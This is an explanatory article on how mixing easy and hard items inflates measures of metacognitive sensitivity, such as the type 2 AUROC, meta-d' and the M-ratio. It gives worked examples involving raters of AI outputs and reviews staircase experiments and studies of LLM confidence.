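# How Mixing Easy and Hard Items Inflates Measured Metacognitive Sensitivity

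## What confidence ratings can show and how they are scored

Metacognition is a person's knowledge of their own thinking. Psychologists often study it by asking people a question and then asking how confident they are in their answer. People make the same two judgements when they check the work of AI systems. For example, a rater might read several hundred answers from a language model, decide whether each one is correct, and rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 4. Anyone who relies on those decisions will want to know whether they are more likely to be right when the rater is more confident.

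A rater judges whether each item (here, an AI output) is sound or faulty and rates their confidence in that answer. Psychologists call the judgment the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task. Calling a faulty output faulty is a right answer, and calling it sound is a wrong one. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a rater's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

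### Sensitivity and bias

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an invented person who gets 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. She rates her chance of being right at 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

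A second person is also right 60% of the time but says "60%" for every answer. Their average confidence matches their accuracy, but their ratings are useless for finding errors. If both people had judged 100 AI outputs and a supervisor had time to recheck 40, the first person's lower ratings would identify all 40 wrong answers. With the second person's ratings, the supervisor could only choose at random.

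Overconfidence and underconfidence are forms of metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low ratings. A supervisor who knows that a rater is overconfident can correct for it by lowering every rating. This doesn't help with the second rater, whose ratings carry no information about which answers are wrong. A good measure of sensitivity should therefore not depend on the overall level of confidence, and much of the work on measurement has aimed to meet this requirement.

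### Signal detection theory

The standard tools come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two categories apart from their readiness to choose one of them. Each item gives the rater some internal evidence, in this case an impression of how faulty the output is. Faulty outputs produce stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so the two categories overlap. The theory models the impressions from each category as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and in the simplest version both curves have the same spread. The rater sets a criterion on the evidence scale and calls an output faulty when the impression exceeds it.

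Type 1 sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation. Two observable rates are enough to estimate it. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the rater calls faulty, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater calls faulty. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.75) = 0.67.

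Suppose a rater judges 400 faulty and 400 sound outputs, correctly flagging 75% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 25% of the sound ones. This rater's d' is z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 1.35. A more suspicious colleague flags 91% of the faulty outputs and 50% of the sound ones. The colleague is less accurate, at about 70% compared with 75%, but has a d' of z(0.91) − z(0.50) = 1.34. The two raters therefore tell sound from faulty outputs about equally well and differ only in where they set the criterion.

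Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, model confidence by adding further criteria on both sides of the original one. The further the evidence lies from the original criterion, the higher the rating. Evidence that barely exceeds it gives "faulty, confidence 1", and very strong evidence gives "faulty, confidence 4".

### From a table of ratings to a score

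Suppose the first rater above, with 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones, used the four ratings as follows.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers at this rating or higher | Share of wrong answers at this rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 20 | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 126 | 30 | 49% | 25% |
| 2 | 132 | 50 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are enough to draw the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. If only a rating of 4 counts as "high confidence", the rater was highly confident on 28% of the right answers (the type 2 hit rate) and 10% of the wrong ones (the type 2 false alarm rate). If a rating of 3 also counts, the rates are 49% and 25%, and if a rating of 2 counts as well, they are 71% and 50%. The curve has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, and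 it connects (0, 0), these three points and (1, 1).

The area under this line is the type 2 AUROC. The area between neighbouring points is the horizontal step times the average of the two heights, so the first strip is 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014. The other three are 0.058, 0.150 and 0.428, which brings the total to 0.65. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Here the right answer has the higher rating in 52% of such pairs and the ratings tie in another 26%, which gives 65%. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

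Phi, an even simpler measure, is the Pearson correlation between confidence and accuracy across items, with accuracy coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the table, phi is 0.23. Fleming and Lau point out that bias affects phi. A person who rates almost everything low out of modesty will show a weak correlation, however much they know about their errors.

In theory the AUROC avoids this problem, but in practice it does so only partly. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), Rahnev tested 17 measures on existing data sets. Recoding the ratings to imitate more confident raters raised the AUROC by 0.51 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and phi by 0.81.

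Putting the type 2 rates straight into the formula for d', without using the curve, gives a result that depends on where "high confidence" starts. With this table the result would be 0.70, 0.65 or 0.55 for a starting point of 4, 3 or 2. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not form them, even when the evidence behind sound and faulty outputs does. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) found that this "type 2 d'" could be 0.40 or 0.95 for an ideal observer with a true d' of 1, with quite ordinary placements of the criteria.

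### meta-d' and the M-ratio

Even a sound measure of sensitivity doesn't show how good a rater's confidence should have been, given how well the rater did the task. To address this, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d' in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. The measure assumes an ideal observer who bases confidence on exactly the same evidence as the answers, without losing any of it. Meta-d' is the d' that this observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

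Fitting meta-d' starts with counting how often the rater gave each confidence rating, for each item category and answer. For any value of meta-d' and any set of confidence criteria, the model gives the probability of each rating, given the item's category and the answer. A computer searches for the meta-d' and criteria that make the observed counts most probable. The search keeps the rater's leaning towards "sound" or "faulty" fixed at its observed value relative to d'.

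The procedure fits the ratings for "sound" and "faulty" answers together but gives each answer its own confidence criteria. This matters because placing the criteria at unequal distances from the decision point can make the overall type 2 ROC look worse even though the observer has the same evidence. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau with d' = 2 and criteria at equal distances, an ideal observer is highly confident on 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. With unequal distances, the 59% can drop to 54% while the 14% stays the same.

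For the table above, if the ratings follow the same pattern for both answers, meta-d' comes out at about 1.0. Because meta-d' and d' share a unit, two comparisons are possible:

- The M-ratio is meta-d' / d', here 1.0 / 1.35 = 0.74.
- The difference is meta-d' − d', here −0.35.

An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 and a difference of 0 between meta-d' and d'. Fleming and Lau call metacognitive sensitivity relative to d' "metacognitive efficiency", and they interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence in forming the confidence rating. Two raters with a meta-d' of 1 have equally informative confidence, but if one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2, only the first uses all the available evidence when rating confidence.

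One cause of a low M-ratio is metacognitive noise, which affects the rating but not the answer. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials with d' = 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 only to the evidence used for the ratings. Meta-d' fell to 1.07, an M-ratio of just over half. A low M-ratio does not prove that such noise is present, since other mechanisms can produce the same ratings. M-ratios can also exceed 1, for example when people keep processing an item after answering or know of other influences on their performance (Fleming, 2017, *HMeta-d*).

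Fleming lists three assumptions behind meta-d': a two-choice task, Gaussian evidence with equal spread in both categories, and confidence criteria that stay fixed during the session. Judging an output "sound or faulty" is a two-choice task. For tasks with more options, such as choosing the best of five outputs, Fleming suggests the type 2 AUROC instead. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, advises keeping the equal-spread assumption unless there is evidence about the spreads from a source other than confidence ratings. Barrett and colleagues found meta-d' mostly stable when criteria moved, but unstable when the rates used to calculate it were close to 0 or 1.

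The model also assumes a single d' for the whole data set. This is easy to miss because the assumption has no parameter of its own. For the experiment, Fleming and Lau state the matching condition that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that variation in accuracy and confidence comes from noise inside the observer and not from changes in the items.

### Why easy tasks give high scores, and what researchers do about it

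A rater who is guessing cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are right by chance. As the task gets easier, the two bell curves move apart. Errors then come mostly from evidence that falls just on the wrong side of the criterion, where confidence is low, while most right answers come from evidence far from it. Confidence therefore separates right answers from errors better, even though the rater's insight hasn't changed. For an ideal observer with a neutral criterion and a fine-grained scale, the type 2 AUROC is 0.66 at d' = 1, where 69% of answers are right, and 0.80 at d' = 2, where 84% are.

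The same pattern is strong in real data. Rahnev compared easier with harder items in three data sets, two of them with more than 460 people each. All three measures were higher on the easier items, with an average Cohen's d of 2.47 for meta-d', 2.29 for the type 2 AUROC and 1.34 for phi. So when two raters differ in accuracy, comparing their raw scores is a poor way to tell which of them knows their own errors better.

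One way to correct for difficulty is to divide meta-d' by d', which gives the M-ratio. In Rahnev's comparison, difficulty had little effect on the M-ratio (−0.18). Subtracting d' from meta-d' instead overcorrected (−0.58), making people look worse on easy items. The M-ratio becomes erratic when d' is close to zero, and Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1.

The other remedy is to equate accuracy first, usually with a staircase. Typically, the participant sees two displays in succession and says which one contained a patch of higher contrast. After two right answers in a row, the program reduces the contrast by a fixed step, which makes the next item harder. After any wrong answer, it raises the contrast by a step. Difficulty settles where a step down is as likely as a step up, which happens when the chance of two right answers in a row is one half. If p is the chance of a single right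 answer, then p² = 0.5 and p is about 0.71. Participants who are better at the task end up with smaller contrast differences, but everyone gets about 71% right. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, note that running such a staircase throughout an experiment was becoming common in studies of perception.

Both remedies work with averages. The staircase brings each person's overall accuracy to the same level while the items keep changing, and the M-ratio divides by a single d' computed over all the items on which the rater is scored. According to Rahnev and Fleming, researchers tacitly assume that the variation a staircase introduces does not itself affect the estimate. For people who check AI outputs, the same assumption would mean that two raters who each get 75% right have comparable scores, even if one judged outputs of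 similar difficulty and the other judged a mixture of obvious and near-impossible cases.

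## How pooling easy and hard items raises the score

Rahnev and Fleming show what a mixture can do with an extreme case. In half the trials of a contrast experiment there is no patch to see, so the participant guesses and gets 50% right. In the other half the patch has full contrast and nobody misses it. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a run of medium-contrast trials, but good confidence ratings are now much easier to give. The participant only has to choose "low" when nothing was visible and "high" when the patch was obvious. With 100 trials of each kind, the counts are:

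| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (full contrast) | 100 | 0 |
| Low confidence (zero contrast) | 50 | 50 |

The type 2 hit rate is 100/150 = 0.667 and the type 2 false alarm rate is 0/50 = 0. With only two ratings, the ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (hit rate − false alarm rate).

Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833. Phi comes from the same four counts. The numerator is the product of the two "matching" cells minus the product of the other two, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

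phi = (100 × 50 − 0 × 50) / √(100 × 100 × 150 × 50) = 0.577.

The rater in the earlier table of 800 AI outputs also got 75% right, but had an AUROC of only 0.65 and a phi of 0.23, even though that rater could tell some right answers from wrong ones on similar items and this participant can't. This participant gives the same low rating to lucky and unlucky guesses on the zero-contrast trials, and makes no errors on the full-contrast trials. Rahnev and Fleming add that practically everyone would respond this way, so all participants would get the same very high score and any real differences between them would disappear.

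### Sorting the pairs by difficulty level

A difficulty level is a group of items on which a given rater has about the same chance of being right. An item pool is all the items that go into a score, and it can contain many levels. Rahnev and Fleming use "metacognitive inflation" for the rise in a measured score when an analysis combines several levels instead of using one.

The type 2 AUROC compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. In a mixed pool, the two may come from the same difficulty level or different ones. Suppose level k makes up a share wₖ of the items and the rater gets a proportion pₖ of them right. Overall accuracy P is the sum of wₖpₖ over all levels. A randomly chosen right answer then comes from level k with probability wₖpₖ / P, and a randomly chosen wrong answer with probability wₖ(1 − pₖ) / (1 − P). Right answers therefore come disproportionately from easy levels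 and wrong answers from hard ones.

Let Aⱼₖ be the chance that a right answer from level j has higher confidence than a wrong answer from level k, with ties counted as half. Adding up all combinations of levels gives

pooled AUROC = Σⱼ Σₖ [wⱼpⱼ / P] × [wₖ(1 − pₖ) / (1 − P)] × Aⱼₖ.

When j and k are the same level, A is the rater's AUROC on that level alone. These terms measure within-level sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers among items of one difficulty level. The other terms compare answers across levels. A rater can do well on most of those pairs through difficulty tracking, which means giving lower confidence to harder items whether or not the answer is wrong.

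The same formula appears in research on algorithmic fairness, where the groups are made up of people. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove it for risk scores and call the cross-group terms xAUC. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in clinical machine learning, gives the two-group version, which has two within-group terms and two cross-group terms.

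The pooled score can be higher than the score for any single level, because it includes the cross-level terms and so is not an average of the level scores. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the first question and one on the second, and its certainty is 1 for every answer to the first and 0 for every answer to the second. Within each question, every answer has the same certainty, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all twenty answers, it is 0.9. In 81% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer comes from the first question and the wrong one from the second, and these pairs count as successes. In 1% it is the other way round, and the remaining 18% are ties.

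### A mixture that beats the ideal observer

The zero-contrast example is unusual because one level contains no errors and the other is guesswork. A milder mixture has nearly the same effect. Suppose a rater judges 500 hard items with 55% accuracy and 500 easy items with 95% accuracy. The rater recognises which items are easy and rates all of them "high" and all the hard ones "low". Answers at the same level all have the same rating, so sensitivity within each level is zero.

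| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (easy items) | 475 | 25 |
| Low confidence (hard items) | 275 | 225 |

There are 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, so accuracy is again 75%. The type 2 hit rate is 475/750 = 0.633 and the false alarm rate is 25/250 = 0.100. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.633 − 0.100) = 0.767, and phi is 0.46.

For comparison, consider an ideal observer who also gets 75% right, but on items of a single difficulty level. With a neutral criterion this takes a d' of 2 × z(0.75) = 1.349. As Fleming and Lau explain, d' and the criterion completely determine the best possible type 2 ROC curve. The formulas in Maniscalco and Lau give its points. If the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies further than a distance t from the criterion, then

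type 2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − t) / Φ(d'/2)

type 2 false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − t) / Φ(−d'/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two denominators are 0.75 and 0.25, the observer's proportions of right and wrong answers. Four values of t give these points:

| Distance t | Type 2 false alarm rate | Type 2 hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
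| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Straight lines through these points and the two corners enclose an area of 0.70. With more points, the lines get closer to the true curve, and the area approaches 0.713.

The rater with no within-level sensitivity scores 0.767, higher than the 0.713 scored by an observer who uses all the available evidence. The gap is larger if both have to use the same two-point scale, because an ideal observer who switches from "low" to "high" at the best possible point then scores 0.66.

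### How much the mixture matters

For a rater who gives one rating to all easy items and a lower one to all hard items, the sum reduces to a short formula. If w is the share of easy items,

AUROC = 0.5 + w(1 − w)(p_easy − p_hard) / [2P(1 − P)].

With equal numbers of easy and hard items and overall accuracy fixed at 75%, the score rises in a straight line with the gap in accuracy between the levels:

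| Accuracy on hard and easy items | AUROC without within-level sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 0.500 |
| 70% and 80% | 0.567 |
| 65% and 85% | 0.633 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.700 |
| 55% and 95% | 0.767 |
| 50% and 100% | 0.833 |

The score passes the single-level ideal of 0.713 when the gap reaches about 32 percentage points.

The proportions also matter, because a few hard items in an easy pool raise the score much more than a few easy items in a hard pool. Suppose accuracy is again 95% on easy items and 55% on hard ones, but the pool has 900 easy items and 100 hard ones. Each level now produces 45 errors, so the hard items are a tenth of the pool but contain half of its errors. A rater who gives low ratings to all the hard items and high ratings to all the easy ones gets an AUROC of 0.72. With 100 easy items and 900 hard ones, the same rater gets 0.57. Guggenmos (2021) points out in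 *Measuring metacognitive performance* that this is a problem for comparisons between people, because the inflation might cancel out if everyone had the same mixture, but nothing guarantees that they do.

### Inflation without any knowledge of difficulty

The rater in the 55%/95% example sorts items by difficulty on purpose, but inflation doesn't require this. Suppose a second rater knows nothing about an item's difficulty and bases confidence only on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. This rater has a d' of 0.25 on the hard items and 3.29 on the easy ones, which gives the same accuracies of 55% and 95%. The table applies the pair formula to both raters.

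| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | A, rater who sorts by difficulty | A, observer who uses only the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 57.0% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Hard | Hard | 33.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Easy | Easy | 6.3% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Hard | Easy | 3.7% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | | **0.767** | **0.733** |

The second observer scores 0.733, compared with 0.713 for an ideal observer at a single difficulty level with the same accuracy. Evidence on easy items tends to lie far from the criterion, so confidence follows difficulty automatically. But the second observer scores lower than the rater who only sorts items into two groups, because that rater correctly ranks every pair in the first row, which holds more than half of all pairs.

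A third rater could combine the two skills by placing every easy item above every hard one and using the evidence perfectly to rank answers within each level. This rater's AUROC would be 0.81, only about 0.04 higher than that of a rater who sorts by difficulty alone. The gain is small because most within-level pairs come from hard items, on which even an ideal observer scores only 0.54.

The raters also differ in the last row of the table. The sorting rater is always more confident in an error on an easy item than in a correct answer on a hard one. The observer who uses the evidence is usually more confident in the correct answer, because that observer's errors on easy items come with low confidence.

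### How closely confidence follows difficulty in practice

Pooling raises the score in this way only if accuracy differs between difficulty levels and confidence is higher where accuracy is higher. Both conditions hold in many data sets, including the human data in which Rahnev and Fleming measured inflation.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, give direct evidence on the first condition. They gave image-capable models simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two noisy patches had higher contrast, and varied the strength of the stimulus from ambiguous to obvious. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores (logits) that a model assigned to the two possible answers. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, which got 95.5% of the contrast trials right, stimulus strength alone predicted whether an answer was right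 with an AUROC of 0.952. The model's confidence reached 0.958, and the two together reached 0.970. On a second task, judging whether a shape was round or angular, stimulus strength alone reached 0.908 and confidence reached 0.815.

A rater who reported only the strength of each stimulus would therefore have matched the model's confidence on the first task and clearly beaten it on the second, without any within-level sensitivity. The models did have some within-level sensitivity, since even among trials of similar strength, they were more likely to be right when the gap between the two answer scores was larger. But we can't tell from an AUROC of 0.958 alone how small that contribution might be.

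The same experiments show how confidence in wrong answers changes as items get easier. On the contrast task, Gemma 4's confidence rose with stimulus strength when its answer was right and fell when it was wrong, as the theory predicts for an observer who uses only the evidence. The pattern was weaker on a harder task, in which Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred pictures of simple objects. As the pictures became sharper, confidence in right answers rose in all four analyses. Confidence in wrong answers stayed about flat in three and rose in the fourth, where the model behaved more like the rater who sorts by difficulty and is more confident on easier items even when wrong.

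Zhou and colleagues separated the two kinds of comparison in longer reasoning tasks. Five models answered mathematics and science questions several times each, and the researchers calculated four measures of certainty from the probabilities of the words the models produced. In one test, they checked whether right answers to a question had higher certainty than wrong answers to the same question. In the other, they checked whether average certainty was higher on questions the model got right more often. Certainty did better on the second test for all 20 combinations of model and measure. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance on the first.

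This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the second test averages over many answers, which removes much of the random variation, while the first uses single answers. Even so, averaging does not easily explain the near-chance results within questions, which come close to the artificial case of a rater with no within-level sensitivity.

### When pooling leaves the score unchanged or lowers it

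If one of the two conditions fails, pooling can leave the score unchanged or lower it. Suppose that a rater checks computer code and legal contracts and gets 75% right on both, so the two types are equally difficult. The rater is more confident with code, though, and gives every piece of code a higher rating than any contract. Within each type the AUROC is 0.65. If the two types are equally common, half of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer are within a type and contribute 0.65 on average. The other half are across types, where the right answer has the higher rating only if it is the one about code, which is half the time. The pooled AUROC is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575, lower than for either type alone. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the same effect in classifiers, which can rank cases well within every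 cluster and still get a poor overall AUC because their scores are not comparable between clusters.

If a rater assigns confidence at random, the AUROC is 0.5 with or without pooling. Pooling also leaves the AUROC unchanged for a rater with some within-level sensitivity, if "ignoring difficulty" means that confidence depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, at the levels with 55% and 95% accuracy, such a rater might give high confidence to 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer then has the same success rate, whichever levels they come from, so the AUROC is 0.65 both at each level and for the whole pool.

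This rater still gives high ratings to more of the easy items (59%) than the hard ones (47%), but only because the easy ones contain fewer errors. Now suppose the rater gives high ratings to exactly half the items at each level, and right answers still get high ratings 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The AUROC at each level is still 0.65, but the pooled score drops to 0.62. Right answers on easy items now get high ratings less often than right answers on hard items, so the rater ranks fewer of the most common pairs correctly.

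Confidence can also be higher on harder items. A rater might trust long, technical outputs because they look authoritative, and doubt short ones, even though the technical outputs are harder to check. In the 55%/95% example, a rater who gives "high" to every hard item and "low" to every easy one gets an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.367 − 0.900) = 0.233. A rater who uses the evidence perfectly within both levels but places every hard item above every easy one still gets only 0.27, far below chance.

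The connection between confidence and difficulty is often weak, because the ratings hardly vary. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this for small language models that had to state their confidence. The models were more confident on easier questions, with a correlation of 0.50 between difficulty and mean confidence over 524 questions. But they gave the top rating to 87% to 97% of their answers, and their type 2 AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

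Most pairs in a pool like this are tied, which limits inflation, but the few lower ratings can still raise the score above chance through difficulty alone. If the rater in the 55%/95% example gave the top rating to everything except a random tenth of the hard items, 95% of all ratings would be at the top and the AUROC would be 0.527, even though the rater still couldn't tell right from wrong answers within a difficulty level.

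## What a staircase does to the estimates

A staircase produces a much narrower mixture of difficulty levels than the examples so far, because it presents intermediate levels often and very easy or very hard ones rarely. To test whether even this mixture raises the scores, Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment that Fleming and other colleagues had published in 2010.

In that experiment, 32 people compared two displays that appeared one after the other. Each display had six striped patches, all at 20% contrast except for one patch in one of the displays, which was between 23% and 80%. Participants said which display contained the stronger patch and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, with no feedback until the end. A staircase of the kind described earlier changed the contrast of the stronger patch in steps of 3 percentage points and kept accuracy near 71%.

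Everyone completed six blocks of 100 trials. The contrasts were higher and more variable in the first block, while people were still getting used to the task, so the analysis covers only the other 500 trials. Rahnev and Fleming also left out one participant whose d' was more than three standard deviations above the group average, which left 31 people.

### The same ratings with three amounts of mixing

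Rahnev and Fleming varied the mixture by choosing which of these trials to score. For each person they made three overlapping sets:

- **One contrast:** only the trials at the contrast this person saw most often, about 122 on average.
- **Three contrasts:** the same trials plus those one step above and one step below, about 320 on average.
- **All contrasts:** all 500 trials, as in the original analysis.

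They calculated five measures for each set. Because easier tasks give higher scores, they first compared d' across the sets and found no significant difference (P = 0.49 overall, and at least 0.29 for every pair). This doesn't prove that d' was equal, but its average change can be calculated from the other results. From one contrast to all contrasts, meta-d' rose by 0.238 and meta-d' − d' rose by 0.253, so average d' must have fallen by about 0.015. Better type 1 performance therefore can't explain the higher scores.

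| Measure | Average rise from one contrast to all | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.034 | 0.57 |
| Phi | 0.047 | 0.57 |
| meta-d' | 0.238 | 0.61 |
| M-ratio | 0.178 | 0.59 |
| meta-d' − d' | 0.253 | 0.63 |

All five rises were statistically significant. Participants' AUROCs in the 2010 analysis ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, so a rise of 0.034 is about a sixth of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. The rise in the M-ratio would make someone with a true M-ratio of 0.70 appear to have one of 0.88, so they would seem to lose 12% of the evidence instead of 30%.

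The effect sizes show how much the rise differed between people. A Cohen's d of 0.57 means the average rise was 0.57 times the standard deviation of the individual rises. If those rises followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have scored lower on the full set than on the single contrast. Some of this spread comes from the small number of single-contrast trials. Because the rise varied between people, subtracting 0.034 from everyone's AUROC would not recover their single-contrast scores.

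Adding just the two neighbouring contrasts significantly raised four of the five measures, while the change in phi fell just short of significance (P = 0.061). Going from three contrasts to all of them raised the scores less than going from one to all, but more consistently, with effect sizes above 0.66. Rahnev and Fleming attribute the difference in consistency to the single-contrast scores, which are noisier because they use fewer trials.

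The difference in trial numbers could also have affected the comparison, since small samples can bias these measures up or down. To rule this out, Rahnev and Fleming drew 100 random samples per person from the larger sets, each with as many trials as that person's single-contrast set. A random sample of 122 trials out of 500 keeps the mixture of contrasts but removes the difference in size. They averaged the scores across samples and repeated the comparison. All five measures were still higher for the full mixture than for the single contrast (P below 0.0065 in each case).

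### Why such a narrow mixture matters

It isn't obvious that a staircase should inflate measured metacognitive sensitivity. Consider an ideal observer whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. The contrasts in a staircase roughly follow a bell curve, as does the observer's internal noise. If the strength of the evidence is proportional to the difference in contrast, pooling the trials adds these two sources of variation together, and the sum is a slightly wider bell curve. The pooled data then look exactly like data from a single difficulty level with a slightly lower d', so the observer's AUROC is no higher than at a single level with the same accuracy.

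This suggests that the participants' ratings followed contrast more closely than the ideal observer's would, although real evidence may not grow in proportion to contrast. Participants may have given a higher rating because a patch stood out, even when their answer was wrong. Rahnev and Fleming also think the main cause is that easy and hard trials are simpler to tell apart, and they give metacognitive noise a smaller role.

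A small amount of difficulty tracking can produce a rise of this size. Suppose a rater with no within-level sensitivity gives high ratings to the easier half of the trials and low ratings to the harder half. If overall accuracy is 71%, then by the earlier two-level formula, an accuracy gap of less than 6 percentage points between the halves is enough for a gain of 0.034. People with some within-level sensitivity would need a larger gap, because their ratings already separate many of the same pairs.

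### Whose scores rose most

If the mixture causes the inflation, people with more varied contrasts should show more inflation. Rahnev and Fleming measured each person's stimulus variability as the standard deviation of their contrasts divided by the average contrast. They compared this variability with the person's inflation (the all-contrast score minus the single-contrast score) and with the single-contrast score.

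| Measure | Correlation of variability with inflation | Correlation of variability with single-contrast score |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.43 | −0.64 |
| Phi | 0.44 | −0.63 |
| meta-d' | 0.49 | −0.65 |
| M-ratio | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| meta-d' − d' | 0.50 | −0.61 |

All ten correlations were significant and remained so without the person whose contrasts varied most. But they come from the same ratings by the same 31 people, so the five measures are not independent tests. With so few people, the estimates are also imprecise. For the correlation of 0.43, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.68.

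The negative correlations have several possible explanations. Poor metacognition might make people's answers less consistent, which would make the staircase swing more widely. The swings might also disrupt the ratings. The single-contrast trials came from a session in which the contrast kept changing, and people's confidence on one trial tends to carry over to the next. A person may therefore use the rating scale differently after several clear patches than after several faint ones, and such shifts lower the measured sensitivity. Lapses of attention could also cause both the variable answers and the poor ratings. To distinguish the first two explanations, Rahnev and Fleming suggest measuring metacognition in a separate block with a single contrast and comparing it with variability during a staircase.

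The positive correlations have a different weakness. Because inflation is the all-contrast score minus the single-contrast score, any error in the single-contrast score produces an opposite error in the inflation. Suppose that, by chance, people with variable staircases got misleadingly low scores on their 122 single-contrast trials. Single-contrast scores would then correlate negatively with variability, and inflation would correlate positively with it, even if variability had no effect on inflation. The two sets of correlations are therefore not independent evidence.

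The two correlations can be combined to estimate roughly how staircase variability relates to the all-contrast AUROC, the score researchers normally report. The rises in AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so someone whose variability was one standard deviation above average had about 0.43 × 0.06 = 0.026 more inflation than average. If the single-contrast AUROCs also had a standard deviation of 0.06, this person's single-contrast score was about 0.64 × 0.06 = 0.038 below average. The extra inflation would offset only part of that difference, leaving their all-contrast score about 0.012 below average.

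This helps to explain why two later experiments found no link between staircase variability and scores. McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023), in *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, tested 304 people aged 18 to 83. In a memory task, participants saw a set of items, then chose which of two items had been in it. The staircase changed the size of the set. In a perception task, they judged whether a display had more red or blue shapes, and the staircase changed the difference between the two numbers. The standard deviation of difficulty did not predict the M-ratio in either task. The standardised effects were 0.004 for memory and 0.02 for perception, and both intervals included zero.

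The comparison McWilliams and colleagues made can't separate metacognitive ability from inflation, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that variability was not confounding their estimates. If people with more variable staircases have lower metacognitive ability and more inflation, the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation between variability and M-ratio, even though everyone's score is inflated. Detecting the inflation would require comparison with a score from a single difficulty level. The average M-ratio was 0.55 for perception and 1.07 for memory, and Rahnev names mixed difficulty as one possible reason for M-ratios above 1. Difficulty would have been easy to recognise in the memory task, since participants could see how many items they had to remember.

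The second experiment in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025) compared working memory with iconic memory, the brief visual trace that remains after a display disappears. Variability in the number of items did not significantly predict the type 2 AUROC (P = 0.132). The number of items varied more in the iconic condition, so inflation from the staircase would have raised AUROCs more in that condition. AUROCs were instead higher in the working memory condition, so inflation is unlikely to explain the difference.

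### Did the staircase create the link with brain structure?

The 2010 experiment became known for the finding that people with higher type 2 AUROCs had more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Differences in the nearby white matter also predicted the scores. These AUROCs came from all 500 trials, so they included any inflation from the staircase.

Rahnev and Fleming argue that the staircase probably weakened the correlation between brain structure and metacognitive ability, because a staircase experiment measures ability plus inflation. People with more variable contrasts had more inflation and lower metacognitive ability, so Rahnev and Fleming reason that the inflation acts like noise. Noise in one variable usually weakens its correlation with another, so the correlation with brain structure should be stronger in an experiment with a single contrast.

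This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the correlations alone. Two quantities that correlate with a third in opposite directions need not correlate negatively with each other. With correlations of 0.43 and −0.64, the correlation between I and M could be anywhere from −0.97 to 0.42. Measuring it directly is difficult because I and the estimate of M share the same error.

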